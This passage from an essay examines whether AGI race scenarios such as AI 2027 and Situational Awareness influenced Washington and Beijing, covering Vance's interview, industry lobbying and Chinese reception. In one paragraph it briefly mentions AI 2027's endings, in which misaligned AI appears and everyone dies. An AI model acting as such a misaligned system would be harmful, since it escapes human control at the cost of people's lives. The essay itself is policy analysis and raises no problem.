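Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, has made the fullest case against the race story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke add that these companies use "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify their own race. They accept that rivalry between the two countries over AI is inevitable for now, but they dispute the narrower claim that both are racing to AGI.

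Other critics blame American hawks. Rendall and his co-authors cite the journalist Garrison Lovely's November 2024 essay, *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely found no substantive proof that China was racing to AGI, although a congressional commission had just called for a national project to reach it first. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that a winner-takes-all view of AI has taken hold in Washington and could make conflict more likely, including over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

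China had not begun a visible state drive for AGI by late 2026, which supports the critics' account of the present. Their claim that American talk could push China into one is a forecast, and Rendall and his co-authors say only that China "may feel compelled" to race.

### What Vance took from *AI 2027*

The best-documented case of a scenario reaching a senior official is Vice President JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), Vance told Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if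 America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI".

Readers interpreted this answer in opposite ways. One critic thought *AI 2027* had failed completely because its thriller plot about China had overshadowed its warning about safety. Another reader replied that American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so getting Vance not to dismiss a pause immediately was an achievement. Mowshowitz, in *AI 117 OpenAI Buys Device Maker IO*, also called Vance's reading of the scenario a good surprise.

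The rest of the interview suggests that the scenario changed Vance's mind less than either side thinks. He expected AI to make workers more productive, much as cash machines had changed bank tellers' jobs without eliminating them, and agreed that this implied a fairly slow pace of change. He already had doubts about caution in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, when he told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The interview confirms that Vance read the scenario, but no known decision of his can be traced to it. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions, but that figure does not show how much it influenced those readers.

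### Race language in Washington

Much of Washington's thinking about an AI race predates all four texts. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. After ChatGPT's release that November, the idea spread among officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first.

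Transformer traces these ideas partly through people's careers. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, and had worked for Schmidt's national commission before advising the White House. Theories about a decisive lead therefore seem to have reached the government through its staff before anyone turned them into a popular scenario. *Situational Awareness* may have strengthened them. The congressional commission called for a national project soon afterwards, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay prompted it.

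Donald Trump's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, three months after *AI 2027*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. But the administration used the language of a race without accepting the scenario's main premise. The plan mostly uses "winning" to mean getting other countries to adopt American technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration also loosened controls on chips for China, whereas a government that believed *AI 2027* would probably have tightened them.

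Members of both parties in Congress talk about a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell saying they want to beat China. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, gives examples of lobbyists who cited the race to argue for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

In one case, President Trump publicly gave the race as a reason for less caution. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, describes an order that would have created a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. Trump postponed it on 21 May 2026, telling reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit new models for review 30 days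 before release. Politico attributed the delay to opposition from David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, so competition with China may not have been the real reason. Nothing on record connects the decision to any of the scenarios.

### Who profits from the story

Companies have cited the threat from China to oppose particular laws. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Transformer has strong evidence that companies promoted the race for their own ends, but they were doing so before the best-known scenarios appeared and would probably have continued without them.

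Aschenbrenner has the clearest financial interest among the scenario writers. Lawfare reported in June 2024, as his essay came out, that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. By May 2026, according to Transformer, the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chip and data-centre companies. Those investments do well if companies build AI faster, and a race with China gives companies a reason to build faster. He therefore profits if others act on his argument, though he may still be sincere, since someone who believed it would also want to invest.

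The fund is also the best evidence that one of these texts influenced investors. But it is small compared with the AI investment boom. The largest cloud companies were expected to borrow about 200 times the amount the fund managed in 2026 alone. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes the broader claim that stories about AGI and a race with China help to justify projects such as the $500 billion Stargate venture. These stories may have helped win political support for Stargate, but OpenAI also needed more chips to serve its paying customers.

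The interests behind *Superintelligence Strategy* are harder to interpret. Schmidt has invested in AI and defence companies, and the national commission he chaired recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. Wang's Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company's interests explain that advertisement better than they explain the paper he co-published about six weeks later, which warned that a bid for AI dominance would provoke sabotage.

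Kokotajlo's record suggests otherwise. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. One critic still reads *AI 2027* as favourable to OpenAI. China's AI is misaligned in both endings and America's in only one, so a reader could conclude that safety and American victory require the same policy. This is a fair criticism of the plot, but the race ending weakens it, because an American company keeps its lead and everyone dies.

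Two critics of the race story, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, co-wrote the paper on which much of Transformer's article is based, so the article doesn't independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy. The article's claim about their influence is more credible because it is unflattering to the funder.

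### How the texts read in China

American writing about a race can become self-fulfilling only if Chinese officials see it as evidence of hostile plans. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese online coverage of *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and an essay by Amodei. The summaries were urgent and credible, but they often avoided the contest with America and the Communist Party's control. Early Chinese reports on *AI 2027* had a similar gap. Many Chinese readers therefore get a warning about the technology without the American strategy. But officials and specialists can read the originals, and *Situational Awareness* openly argues for American dominance.

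Official statements seem to do more damage than stories. Samm Sacks, an analyst at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, which describes a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Another visitor to China asked people what might make Beijing join the race. Most didn't know, but one suggestion was a prominent, state-led American project, especially one aimed at dominance.

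Essays by company leaders may also matter more than fiction. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly while denying rivals advanced chips. Under his proposal, authoritarian countries could then become more democratic and share the benefits, or face a militarily superior alliance. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, considers how this thinking looks from Beijing under the heading "they're trying to do it again", shortly after a segment on China's century of humiliation by foreign powers. Because Amodei runs an AI company, a Chinese official has more reason to treat his proposal as a plan than to treat a story about an imaginary company as one.

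### The replies

A note to the *AI 2027* scenario acknowledges that some writers present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true. "We emphatically are not doing this," the team wrote, adding that it hoped the events would not happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, agree that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one. This answers a charge of bad faith, but publishing a warning can still encourage a race unintentionally.

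*AI 2040* is the team's better answer, because it gives readers a detailed alternative to racing. If Vance worried that China wouldn't pause, its plan for checking whether China had paused responds directly to that worry. But the second scenario can correct a false impression left by the first only if it reaches the same readers.

Defenders can also point out that the rivalry is older than the stories. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) already described an AI race as long established in practice. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes that framing largely to governments and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. The scenarios therefore cannot be the original cause of the rivalry, but they could still have made it worse by turning a long competition over industry and weapons into a short one that a single breakthrough would decide.

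Ferguson, a historian, thinks the danger comes from what the two powers are doing. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. Only money and physical limits hold either back. He considers Beijing's fear rational because the United States has better chips and models and has declared that it wants global dominance. If he is right, China would have cause for alarm even without published scenarios.

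Ferguson thinks that writing can make the fear worse. He suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's role in the American war against Iran but frightened America's adversaries anyway. He wants an arms control agreement, and thinks China needs one now because it is behind, whereas the Soviet Union wouldn't discuss limits until it had caught up. To show the urgency, he argues that China may try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before America can attack Chinese computer systems. He has little direct evidence that China intends this. A hawk could cite the same passage as a reason to arm faster, so an argument for détente can carry the same risk as a race story.

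### What would show an effect

Researchers could look for influence in several places.

| Evidence | Sign that stories encourage a race | Sign that they restrain one |
|---|---|---|
| American memos and memoirs | Officials cite a scenario when they reject a safety rule | Officials cite one when they propose talks |
| An experiment in which some officials read a scenario and others don't | Readers think China likelier to race and oppose a pause | Readers think victory more dangerous and support a pause |
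| Chinese internal documents | Analysts treat the texts as American plans | Analysts treat them as warnings about losing control |
| Beijing's decisions | It pools its chips and cites American ambitions | It seeks limits and cites the danger of the technology |

The experiment would be the easiest to run and would separate a text's effect from what its readers already believed. It should test *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* separately, since they may push opinion in opposite directions. The closest existing evidence is RAND's crisis exercise, which linked belief in a first-mover advantage to more aggressive choices but didn't test whether a published story had given anyone that belief.

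The *Qiushi* essay's warning about an intelligence explosion may be a sign of restraint, which the *AI 2027* team would welcome. But the writer could have come across the idea in many other places, including the work of Chinese scientists.
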